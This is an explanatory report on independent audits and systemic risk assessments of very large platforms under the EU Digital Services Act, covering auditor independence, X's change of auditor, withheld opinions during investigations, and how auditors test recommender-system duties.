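# AWO on independent audits and systemic risk assessment under the EU Digital Services Act

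## What does the Digital Services Act require of the largest platforms, and who is AWO?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union regulation of October 2022 that sets duties for online services such as hosting companies, marketplaces, social networks and search engines. It keeps an older rule that a hosting service is not liable for illegal material its users post if it removes the material once it knows about it. It also adds duties to explain moderation decisions, handle complaints and disclose who is behind an advertisement. The strictest duties apply to the largest services, which must study the harm their systems may cause and pay an outside firm to check their compliance every year.

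AWO is a law firm and consultancy that advises NGOs, companies and governments on data rights and platform regulation. Its head office is in London, and it has a policy team in Brussels. It has no official role under the DSA, but its staff have written and spoken about the law since it was a draft. Laureline Lemoine, a senior associate at AWO, called the DSA a "transparency machine" in *Background talk with Laureline Lemoine* (2024), an interview for the Berlin think tank SNV. She expected the average user to notice few striking changes, and the disclosures to serve mostly regulators, researchers and civil society organisations. The largest services' risk assessments and audit reports are a large part of the material now available to those groups.

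### Which services count as very large

The DSA's strictest tier covers very large online platforms and very large online search engines (very large platforms, for short). The European Commission designates a service as very large once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes enough, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of it under Article 33, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*.

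The first designations, in April 2023, covered 17 platforms, including Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter, and two search engines, Bing and Google Search (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2023, *EU Calls For Best Ideas to Facilitate Access to Platform Data*). By February 2025 there were 25 designated services, including Wikipedia, Amazon's store, Temu and Pornhub.

### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with the risk assessment. Under Article 34, in the text of the Act given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), a very large platform must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It does so at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article names four groups of risk:

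- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and data practices influence each risk. The Act does not list disinformation among these risks. Lemoine pointed out that disinformation is mostly legal speech and that the Act does not define it, so platforms address it indirectly, by asking what could harm elections or civic discourse. The platform writes the assessment itself, and she stressed that it also sets its own benchmarks.

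Article 35 then requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate the risks it has found. The article's examples include changing the design of the service, adjusting its algorithms, changing how it shows advertisements, adding protections for children and labelling deepfakes. The platform chooses among them. Lemoine explained that neither the Commission nor a national regulator can dictate a particular moderation decision.

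Under Article 37, the platform must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the DSA at least once a year. Besides the risk assessment, the audit covers all the other due diligence duties in Chapter III of the Act, including those on complaints, terms of service and advertising. It also covers any commitments the platform has made under codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the "audit regulation", sets out the detailed procedure. Before it signs a contract, the platform must verify that the auditor meets the Act's conditions on independence and expertise. A written agreement then lists the duties the auditor will examine, the resources for the audit and the contact points. The platform hands over documents before the work starts and must give access to data, systems and staff on request. It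 may hire several firms or a consortium, since few auditors know both algorithms and fundamental rights law. There can be no gap between audit periods. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with a high but not absolute level of certainty.

If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend how to reach compliance, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes. The platform then has one month to publish its reply in an audit implementation report, which must either describe how it will carry out the recommendations or justify its refusal and set out what it has done instead. The recommendations are therefore not binding. X's first auditor, for example, was FTI Consulting, which was more critical than other auditors. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic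 risk enforcement?*, X hired a different firm, BDO, rather than work towards FTI's recommendations.

At the end of the cycle, Article 42 requires the platform to send its risk assessment, its list of mitigation measures, the audit report and the implementation report to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. It must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The platform may remove confidential material from the public version, but it must give the authorities the full text and its reasons for the removals.

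These steps add up to a long delay. For the 19 services that the European Commission designated in April 2023, the duties began to apply in late August 2023, and the first risk assessments were due at the same time. A Commission notice set the deadline for the first audit reports one year later. With the three months allowed for publication, outsiders could not read an assessment from August 2023 until about November 2024. The second full round followed in late November 2025.

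### Who supervises

The Commission is the main enforcer for very large platforms. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* explains that the Commission alone enforces the extra duties of the largest services, including risk assessment, mitigation and audit, while it and national regulators share supervision of the duties that also apply to smaller services. The Commission can open investigations, demand information and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

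In 2026 the European Commission fined two marketplaces over their handling of risk. It fined Temu €200 million for failing to diligently identify and assess the risk of illegal products on its platform, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #9*. A poor risk assessment is therefore a breach even without other failures. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failures in both assessment and mitigation, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*.

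Each member state appoints a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. Coordinators supervise the smaller services established in their country, receive complaints from users and approve vetted researchers, who may then obtain data from very large platforms under Article 40. Lemoine illustrated the division of work with a user in Germany whose reports to Instagram go unanswered. The user complains to the German coordinator, which passes the file to its counterpart in Ireland, where Instagram is established. The Irish coordinator checks that the Commission has no open investigation on the same matter, then looks into the case. A complaint about Instagram's risk assessment would go to the Commission instead.

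The European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the coordinators and chaired by the Commission, first met on 19 February 2024. It advises and coordinates but cannot impose fines. Each year, in cooperation with the Commission, it reports on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the measures against them. It published the second report on 1 July 2026, with attention to the protection of minors (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first report, judged it largely a descriptive compilation.

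### How the audit regulation came about

Article 37 only outlines the audit and empowers the European Commission to fill in the details. The Commission treated this as urgent. In autumn 2022 it put the audit rules and the supervisory fees ahead of most other secondary legislation the DSA calls for, according to the DSA Observatory (2024). In the explanation it sent to the Council with the final text, the Commission said that published audit reports should give the public a basis for comparing platforms.

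The Commission opened a draft of the regulation for comment on 5 May 2023 and closed the consultation on 2 June. Seven researchers at the universities of Luxembourg, Utrecht and Maastricht were among those who responded, in *Feedback on the European Commission's draft procedures on conducting independent audits* (Aade, Annabell and colleagues, 2023), dated 2 June. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 October 2023. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 2 February 2024 and entered into force on 22 February.

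By then the first platforms had been under the DSA's duties for about six months, so their first audits had to cover a period that began before the auditing rules were final or in force. The regulation itself describes audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators.

### AWO and its interests

AWO grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that funded AWO, describes the firm's origins in *Introducing a new data rights agency*. Luminate began talking to the future team after the revelations, paid a consultant to develop the business model, and then gave a grant to set the firm up. AWO worked behind the scenes for six months before its public launch, which came about two years after those first conversations. Its name is short for "All Watched Over",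 from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. D&AD's *A.W.O* lists Eric Kind, Ravi Naik and Ben Hayes as the firm's directors at the time of the branding work.

The plan combined three lines of business. Lawyers would bring claims for individuals and challenge government policies in court, consultants would advise organisations on compliance, and a policy team would research subjects such as surveillance and the regulation of online content. Luminate hoped the model would become financially sustainable, which would require fees from clients.

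Mathias Vermeulen and Lemoine write most of AWO's work on the DSA. Vermeulen is a co-founder and director. According to his CPDP conference biography, he advised the Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake on digital policy from 2014 to 2019 and later worked with the Mozilla Foundation on researchers' access to platform data. Lemoine, a lawyer by training, worked at several NGOs and at the Court of Justice of the EU before she joined AWO.

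AWO advises companies as well as NGOs, which is relevant when reading its views. Legal 500's directory entry, *AWO*, lists companies, NGOs, foundations, governments and individuals as clients, and names the UK's data protection regulator as a key client. The firm's own entry in Chambers' *Firm Profile* mentions cases against Google and Meta, work for trade unions and the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and advice to an unnamed "major internet browser provider" on measuring advertising with less intrusion on privacy. In October 2025, AWO (2025) advertised on Bluesky for a senior manager to build up its compliance service.

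AWO has also worked for the Commission, the DSA's chief enforcer, whose digital department commissioned its *Study on the impact of recent developments in digital advertising* (Armitage, Botton and colleagues, 2023). Lemoine was one of its four authors. IAPP's *EU policymakers have adtech in sight for future regulation* quoted the study's finding of "a strong case to reform digital advertising". CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies with a stake in lighter rules, wrote to AWO about the preliminary findings of a later advertising study. It said they concentrated too narrowly on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, and leaned towards the companies those laws cover. It also objected to what it saw as attempts to stretch the DSA to cover fraud.

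AWO has mixed interests, since it litigates against owners of very large platforms, sells compliance advice to businesses and does work commissioned by the European Commission. A demanding and complicated DSA probably brings it work in most of these areas. Neither directory entry lists DSA audits among AWO's services, so there is no sign that it competes with the audit firms.

### AWO's published work on the DSA

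Much of this work concerns researchers' access to data under Article 40. The interview of February 2024 and the guide of November 2023 bear most directly on risk assessments and audits. None of the items is a submission on the draft audit regulation. In date order:

- 2021: Vermeulen, in *The Keys to the Kingdom*, argued that data protection law need not stop platforms from opening their data to independent researchers. The essay predates the final DSA.
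- 25 January 2022: Hendrix (2022), in *What's Next for the Digital Services Act*, interviewed Vermeulen just after the European Parliament's first vote on the law.
- 23 April 2022: Vermeulen (2022), in *The Digital Services Act*, explained the political deal on the text, reached after 16 hours of negotiation.
- Undated, from the time when the Commission was drafting the secondary rules: Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*, a podcast, put open questions about implementation to Vermeulen and to Asha Allen of the Center for Democracy and Technology.
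- 30 April 2023: Vermeulen and Lemoine presented the Commission's call for evidence on data access and called Article 40 the potential "sleeping giant" of the law.
- 1 November 2023: Lemoine and Vermeulen, in *The extraterritorial implications of the Digital Services Act*, listed ways for organisations outside the EU to take part. Such a body could give regulators evidence of risks that a platform had missed, or even serve as an auditor if it met the conditions of Article 37.
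- 27 February 2024: Lemoine's hour-long interview with SNV covered risk assessment, complaints, data access and enforcement.
- 29 October 2024: Vermeulen (2024), in *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, made six observations on the draft data access rules. He welcomed a duty on platforms to publish an inventory of the data they hold.
- Monthly, with issues up to at least November 2025: the Algorithm Governance Roundup, AWO's newsletter for organisations that work on algorithm governance, mainly in the UK and EU. Issue 23, from summer 2025, covered the EU's investigation of TikTok under the DSA. The November 2025 issue carried an interview with Dave Buckley of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for auditing proprietary systems.

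## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the platform be independent?

A very large platform chooses its auditor, agrees the contract and pays the fee. To protect the auditor's independence, Article 37(3) of the DSA restricts what other work the auditor may do for the platform and how the platform may pay it. The article does not stop a platform from replacing an auditor after an unfavourable report. X changed auditors after its critical first audit, and its case is the clearest test so far of how well these restrictions protect independence.

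### The conditions in Article 37(3)

The auditor must be independent of the platform and of any company connected to it, and must have no conflict of interest with either. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the second audit of X, reproduces the article's specific rules on money and other work:

- The firm has not sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it commits not to sell any in the 12 months after.
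- It has not audited the platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee does not depend on the result of the audit.

The firm also needs proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. It must have proven objectivity and professional ethics, which it shows mainly by following codes of practice or professional standards.

The ban on non-audit services covers only those related to the audited matters. In a recital to the audit regulation (an explanatory passage before the articles), the European Commission gives examples: consultancy on governance or software, training, building or maintaining systems, content moderation work, and internal checks of DSA compliance, even one-off tests. The firm that audits a company's annual accounts can still audit its DSA compliance at the same time. BDO states in its declaration of interests that it performs assurance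 engagements "and related permissible professional services" for X, but does not list them.

When several firms share an audit, or the main firm hires subcontractors, each must meet the conditions on independence and ethics, but they can meet the expertise condition jointly. An accounting firm could therefore bring in a small laboratory that understands recommender systems. But a specialist that advised the platform on the same matters in the past year could not take part, even in a small role. The audit report should state which firm was responsible for which part.

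### Who checks the auditor?

The platform makes the first check on an auditor before signing the contract, and no public authority has to approve its choice. The European Commission suggests that the platform look at past contracts, certificates, declarations and earlier audit reports. A firm can prove its expertise through practical experience, academic work or previous audits.

The next year's audit provides a second check, because it must examine whether the platform complied with Article 37 the previous time. If the same firm carried out both audits, it must explain how it kept its assessment objective. According to Albert, 19 services had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, and only AliExpress and X had changed auditors. The auditors of the other 17 were therefore reviewing their own appointment.

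When BDO replaced FTI Consulting as X's auditor, it could have examined FTI's independence, but the procedures it published under Article 37(3) concern BDO itself. BDO recorded that it had sold X no prohibited services, that X had confirmed the fee did not depend on the result, and that X had judged BDO to have the right expertise. On that basis, it rated X's compliance with the article as positive.

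Outsiders can verify little of this. The audit regulation requires the auditor to annex its contract with the platform and the evidence of its independence and expertise. In the public version of BDO's report, the page for the contract contains only the word "confidential". FTI's audit of X, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), omits the evidence of expertise. FTI explained that it could not control who would read it, and invited interested parties to write in.

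FTI's assurance about other work for X is also narrower than Article 37(3), which applies to the whole organisation. FTI said that the professionals it had deployed had done no other work for X in the preceding 12 months. It added that it had checked the firm for conflicts of interest, so the wording does not prove a breach, but a reader cannot tell whether other FTI staff were advising X during that year.

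The ethics condition relies heavily on professional codes, and both firms cited some, but such codes do not guarantee good conduct. Albert notes that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA.

### The arguments in the 2023 consultation

AWO does not appear to have published a response to the draft, perhaps because the consultation overlapped with the one on researchers' access to data. In SNV's response, *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) complained that the overlap forced the same experts, with limited resources, to answer both.

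AWO's later comments do not address this either. In a February interview, transcribed in SNV's *DSA enforcement starts now* (2024), Lemoine spoke of "independent auditors" but did not discuss who pays them. She did say that vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and she expected their findings to help the auditors.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two non-profits that test platforms from the outside, argued against client-paid audits in *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023). They wrote that even a well-intentioned auditor has a reason to please a powerful client, because it wants to keep a lucrative contract. They expected most of the work to go to large consulting firms, which they said often lack expertise in human rights and answer mainly to their shareholders. They also argued that the same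 incentive still does damage in financial auditing, and cited the Enron and Wirecard scandals. A clause in BDO's report supports part of their concern. Under the clause, which is of a kind common in accountants' reports, BDO accepts responsibility for its work only to X, unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics also asked who would oversee the auditors. They observed that a researcher who wants platform data under Article 40 must first satisfy a national regulator, while an auditor needs to satisfy only the platform. They wanted clearer criteria for expertise, outside oversight of the choice of auditor and of the redactions in published reports, and access for vetted researchers to the unredacted versions. The final regulation gives examples of how a firm can prove its expertise, but it leaves the platform to check that proof and does not provide for the outside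 oversight or the researchers' access.

The two groups also proposed public funding for audits by organisations that have no contract with the platform. The money could come, for example, from the supervisory fees that very large platforms already pay. Both groups carry out such audits, so they would have been natural candidates for the funding. The regulation includes no such fund.

Auditors who work without a contract don't depend on the platform for payment, but the platform may still be able to stop their work. In 2021, Facebook invoked its terms of service to force AlgorithmWatch to close an Instagram project that relied on data donated by volunteers. FTI had a legal right of access when it audited X, but it reported that it had gathered less evidence in some areas because X regarded the information as commercially sensitive or legally privileged.

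Jaursch and colleagues accepted that platforms would hire their auditors but found it unclear how a platform should judge a firm's independence. The final text gives examples of prohibited services and suitable evidence, which help. But it does not limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, and such a limit would be directly relevant to the worry about lucrative contracts. Jaursch and colleagues also asked for more detail on which organisation did which task in a joint audit, which the final rules require.

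The audit firm Mazars (2023) wrote that the DSA would work only if enough firms with the right expertise were able and willing to carry out the audits in the long run. It feared that the new market would become as concentrated as financial auditing, in which case one firm's failure in another line of work could disrupt DSA audits. It asked the Commission to monitor the market after the first round of appointments and to step in if necessary. Mazars also wanted an article of the regulation to list the prohibited services, so that firms would know before bidding whether they were eligible. The Commission left its examples of such services in the recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

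Mazars competes with the largest accounting firms, so it had its own reasons to warn about concentration, but EY, Deloitte and KPMG did carry out 17 of the first 19 audits. Mazars also took the risk of capture seriously and, like the two non-profits, cited a study of it by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt.

Strict independence rules can make the audit market more concentrated. Few firms have the necessary skills, and any firm that advises a platform on DSA compliance cannot audit that platform for at least a year.

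### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI's audit of X covered the year to 23 August 2024, so the investigation was under way for most of that period. FTI still reached conclusions on the disputed duties, and addressed the overlap in a short statement that its report was not meant to prejudge any proceedings by the EU institutions.

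FTI's conclusions about X were mixed. It rated X "positive with comments" on the yearly risk assessment required by Article 34(1), although X completed its first assessment in September 2023, after the August deadline. It also found that X's public repository of advertisements largely complied with the Act, even though the Commission was investigating the repository.

FTI gave X negative conclusions on Article 34(2), which lists the factors a platform must consider, and on mitigation under Article 35(1). According to Albert, no other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on either article. FTI found, for example, that X had not assessed each of its recommender systems for systemic risks. It also objected to how X treated "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a mitigation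 measure, while FTI expected X to examine whether it also created risks.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on the two articles, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the duties require, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. In March 2025, X agreed terms with BDO for the next audit.

BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). It found no breach, and wrote that without the ten gaps its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments". Because of the gaps, its opinion was "negative", the same as FTI's, even though FTI had found X in breach of several duties.

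The two firms also disagreed about a duty outside the investigation. Article 28(1) requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. FTI reached a negative conclusion because X accepted the age that users entered unless it had evidence to the contrary. FTI considered X's process for removing underage users robust but insufficient. A year later, BDO reached a positive conclusion, relying on X's removal of under-13s and its limits on the advertising shown to under-18s. X may have improved its safeguards in the meantime, but BDO does not mention any stronger age check in its published procedures. The firms seem to have applied different standards to much the same controls.

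Albert suggests that X picked an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions, because BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised withholding them. The sequence of events is consistent with this, but X's motives are not public. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence.

Whatever X's motive for changing auditors, the conditions in Article 37(3) did not prevent it. A platform may not make the fee for an audit depend on the result, but it can consider the result when it awards the next contract. This supports the non-profits' argument about incentives. FTI's report is evidence against that argument, because it was critical even though X had chosen and paid FTI. X was still free to avoid a second critical audit from FTI by hiring another firm.

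### Opinions withheld during investigations

BDO was following an established practice. In a position paper, the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In his review for the DSA Observatory, the lawyer Daniel Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY left out for Facebook and six that KPMG left out for TikTok. Both lists include the protection of minors.

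The firms' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO wrote that it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons and criteria behind the proceedings against X to identify all the relevant risks and design adequate tests. Albert thinks the firms are also motivated by fear of liability, because a clear opinion could later conflict with the Commission's findings and expose the auditor to a legal or professional challenge. That risk would be as great for a favourable opinion as for a critical one.

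Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. He considers three possible defences and rejects them all:

- **Sensitive information.** Article 42(5) lets a platform remove such information from the published report. It does not let the auditor leave out the work.
- **Lack of cooperation.** An auditor might have an excuse if the platform had refused to help, but EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully.
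- **Self-incrimination.** The principle could at most prevent the authorities from using the information to impose a fine, and companies have only a limited right to invoke it. The auditors did not raise it.

The auditors' best support in the text is Article 37(5), which requires an auditor who was unable to audit something, or to express an opinion, to explain why. The audit regulation has a similar rule, which BDO cited. Both provisions allow for gaps, but neither specifies whether an open investigation makes an auditor unable to reach a conclusion. Auditors need a high level of certainty, not absolute certainty, and the platform itself holds most of the evidence about its systems. Missing evidence could justify a cautious conclusion, or a note about what the auditor had not seen. It is a weaker reason for not testing at all, and FTI tested X's risk management during an open investigation.

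Holznagel, by contrast, thinks the opening of proceedings against a platform should lead its auditor to do more testing. The audit regulation requires an auditor to carry out tests when it has reasonable doubts about a platform's compliance, and outside warnings can raise such doubts. He counts the opening of proceedings as one of those warnings.

By December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice, according to Albert. That month it fined X €120 million over transparency duties, but it was still investigating X's handling of systemic risks two years after opening the case. Albert warns that if auditors also stay silent while a platform appeals in court, the disputed duties could go without an audit opinion for years.

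## How do auditors test compliance, and who sets the standard?

To judge whether a platform complied with a duty, an auditor must decide what the duty requires and how much evidence is enough. The DSA leaves many of its terms open. For example, a platform must handle certain complaints "without undue delay" and suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. The audit regulation prescribes the steps of an audit in some detail, but largely lets platforms set the benchmarks for such terms.

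### The steps of an audit

The platform first gives the auditor a description of its internal controls for each duty. These are any measures it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance, such as a routine check that staff answer complaints on time. The platform also provides its past and present measurements and its benchmarks, which are the targets it uses to judge whether it complies. It must also explain who makes decisions and how its algorithmic systems interact.

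The auditor then analyses the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion and writes a plan. For each duty, the plan lists the audit criteria, the intended tests and evidence, and a "materiality threshold", the point at which errors or departures from the rules would reasonably change the result. The threshold can be a number or a description. The audit report must include any later changes to the plan.

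Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation requires the auditor to examine and test the platform's internal controls for every duty. The auditor must also carry out "substantive analytical procedures", which means analysing information such as system logs to infer whether the platform complied. It must test compliance directly only if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. For algorithmic systems, the Commission suggests reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, collecting data from the live service, and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to defeat a safeguard.

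The duty to publish transparency reports on content moderation is fairly simple to audit. The auditor checks that the report came out on time, is in the right format, is complete and has accurate figures. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the 19 audits of the first cycle and found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every service's disclosures. Most auditors had compared samples from the reports with internal data, but few had systematically compared the reports with the public database in which platforms log individual moderation decisions. Auditors could therefore have missed contradictions between the reports and the database.

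Auditors can rarely examine everything, and the regulation allows them to take samples. The platform may not interfere with the choice of samples. A sample must represent the whole audit period, including any changes to the service, and take account of personalisation where that matters. A recommender system (the software that selects and ranks what each user sees) may work well for one group of users and badly for another, so the Commission suggests sampling from each group that personalisation creates. The audit report must justify the sample size and the sampling method.

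The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, based on evidence that must be relevant, sufficient and reliable. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, however many duties the platform has met. CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023) called this disproportionate and asked for a more holistic judgement. It also objected that a short lapse could produce a negative conclusion even if the platform had already corrected it. The final text kept the rule, though the auditor must record when a breach lasted for only part of the period. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how well a platform performed, and the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

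Each recommendation also addresses a specific duty and comes with a timeframe. If the auditor proposes a particular measure, it must explain how the measure would affect the materiality threshold, so the platform can see what would have changed the conclusion.

### Audit risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches an incorrect conclusion or opinion. The auditor must analyse it for each duty before starting its procedures, and update the analysis if new evidence changes the picture. The regulation names three components:

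- **Inherent risk** is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its context or the duty itself. A video app popular with children has a high inherent risk under the duty to protect minors.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the platform's internal controls fail to prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time. A misstatement is an error, omission or misrepresentation in what the platform gives the auditor.
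- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters for its conclusion.

The auditor has to take the first two risks as it finds them, but it can reduce detection risk by testing more. Textbooks on financial auditing express the relationship as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If the auditor finds that the controls do not work, control risk rises to 100% and the limit on detection risk falls to 6.25%. The auditor would then need larger samples or more direct tests.

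These figures are only an illustration, as the regulation sets no formula or numerical levels. Auditors must consider the three risks and reduce audit risk until they can reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance. Two competent firms could therefore do very different amounts of work on the same duty.

The model also fits the DSA less neatly than it fits company accounts. In accounts, all three risks concern a wrong figure, but in the audit regulation, inherent risk concerns a breach of the law, while the other two concern wrong information from the platform. These are separate problems, because a platform can accurately describe an unlawful process. Aade and colleagues found the definition of inherent risk confusing because audits are supposed to examine illegal content on social media, among other things, and they could not see why the draft set such risks apart. Jaursch and colleagues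 complained more broadly that the draft often seemed to borrow its terms from fields unrelated to platform oversight.

### Whose benchmarks?

The May 2023 draft expected auditors to define the audit criteria. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a commentary by the researcher Anna Morandini, large audit firms objected that this was not normally their role, would weaken their independence and make reports hard to compare, and could start a race to the bottom. They wanted the Commission, an independent body or, for the time being, the platforms to develop the criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) records similar concerns in its summary of the 44 consultation replies. Some respondents suggested leaving the criteria to third parties, possibly through formal standards.

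CCIA Europe went further, arguing that professional standards forbid auditors to give legal advice and that the regulation should say they cannot be asked to interpret the law. It proposed that the first audits leave out any duty that was still too vague and start with "binary" duties, which a platform either meets or does not.

The final text requires auditors to define their criteria "on the basis of" the information the platform provides, including its benchmarks. Deloitte, itself a DSA auditor, wrote on its regulation blog that numerous audit providers and platforms had asked for this. In its reading, the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own. An auditor who disagrees with a benchmark can still say so in a "positive with comments" conclusion.

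Morandini read the same text differently, as leaving auditors to define the criteria. The wording allows some room for both readings, since "on the basis of" does not mean "identical to". But one of the regulation's recitals supports Deloitte's reading. Under that recital, an auditor who finds a platform compliant by the platform's own benchmarks, but has remarks about those benchmarks, should give a conclusion of "positive with comments".

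Holznagel argues that a platform's benchmark cannot settle what the law means. Article 37 of the DSA requires an audit of compliance with the DSA, and a platform may misinterpret it. He would let auditors adopt the platform's metrics but not its reading of the duties. This is the stronger legal argument, because the Commission's regulation supplements the DSA and cannot lower the DSA's standard. A non-binding recital is also a weak basis for lowering that standard.

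The first auditors mostly followed the platforms' interpretations of their duties. Holznagel found that EY's audit of Facebook used the text of each duty as the audit criterion and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where one existed. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

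Some of these definitions are generous to the platform. Facebook treats 72 hours as "timely" when it reverses a decision after a complaint. It considers users to "frequently" post manifestly illegal content once they reach seven violations in a year, and it then blocks them for 24 hours, only in a limited geographic area. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. But outsiders might not have learned of either benchmark without the audit reports, and now regulators and critics can at least challenge them.

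The audit firms have a point about their role, since financial auditors apply accounting standards written by others, and a firm that writes the standard it applies has a great deal of discretion. But using each platform's own benchmarks still leaves audits hard to compare, because two platforms can both receive a positive conclusion for meeting different targets. It also lets the audited company influence the pass mark. Zornetta quotes a Mozilla commentary that compares the benchmarks to an "answer key" supplied by the platforms. A common external standard would address both problems, and the DSA allows the Commission to promote voluntary standards for audits. Morandini notes that the Commission preferred to let practice develop first because it thought detailed rules would be premature.

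AWO does not appear to have published a view on audit criteria or testing methods. Lemoine's remark that platforms set their own benchmarks was about the risk assessment, and she did not say what an auditor should do with those benchmarks.

### One duty, six audits

The rules on recommender systems show how much the choice of criteria and tests can matter. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language. If a platform offers several ways to rank content, it must let users switch between them at any time through a "directly and easily accessible" control. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like.

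*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how platforms and auditors handled these duties in the first cycle. The definitions differed. For Pinterest, "directly and easily accessible" meant that the option first appeared as a pop-up and was then one click away. Snapchat's definition required only that the tools be available to all users. TikTok removed its definition from the public report. YouTube and X did not define "main parameters", while TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals", which could allow a very general description.

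The auditors then checked the controls in different ways. The TikTok entry comes from *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Chapman.

| Service | Auditor | How the auditor checked the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Reviewed the published description of the system and a sample of changes, apparently as a desk exercise |
| Pinterest | EY | Examined model documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
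| Snapchat | EY | Took a sample of recommender systems and checked that staff had tested and approved them under company policy |
| YouTube | EY | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not obtain enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the audit period |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned substantive testing but lacked the resources to do it |

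Chapman considers the YouTube audit the most robust of those he compared because the auditor examined what the system recommended. Checking code or company policy can show that a control should work, but it may miss a fault in the live service. Chapman also attributes much of the variation between audits to the choice of audit firm. But EY did four of the six audits, so the choice of firm cannot explain the differences among those four. EY seems to have adapted its work to each platform's systems, definitions and documents.

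Facebook's option without profiling shows what a light check can miss. NGOs had complained that the choice did not persist, but according to Holznagel, EY did not mention the problem. EY had not said that Article 38 requires an effective choice, so under its criteria it had no reason to check for one. Holznagel therefore treats missing criteria and limited testing as connected failures.

He also found little sign of ambitious testing elsewhere. EY said it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and the automatic reply. An auditor could instead send many reports and measure the response, as an evaluation under an earlier German law did. In several first-cycle audit reports, EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, even though some of the duties they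 were auditing concern those systems.

### A closer study of four audits

Solarova and colleagues, who work at a Slovak research institute, examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They chose three duties that depend on algorithms: user control over recommendations, the ban on advertising to minors based on profiling, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Two researchers read each report in full. For each platform and duty, the team then recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limitations and conclusion, and looked for patterns across the 12 combinations.

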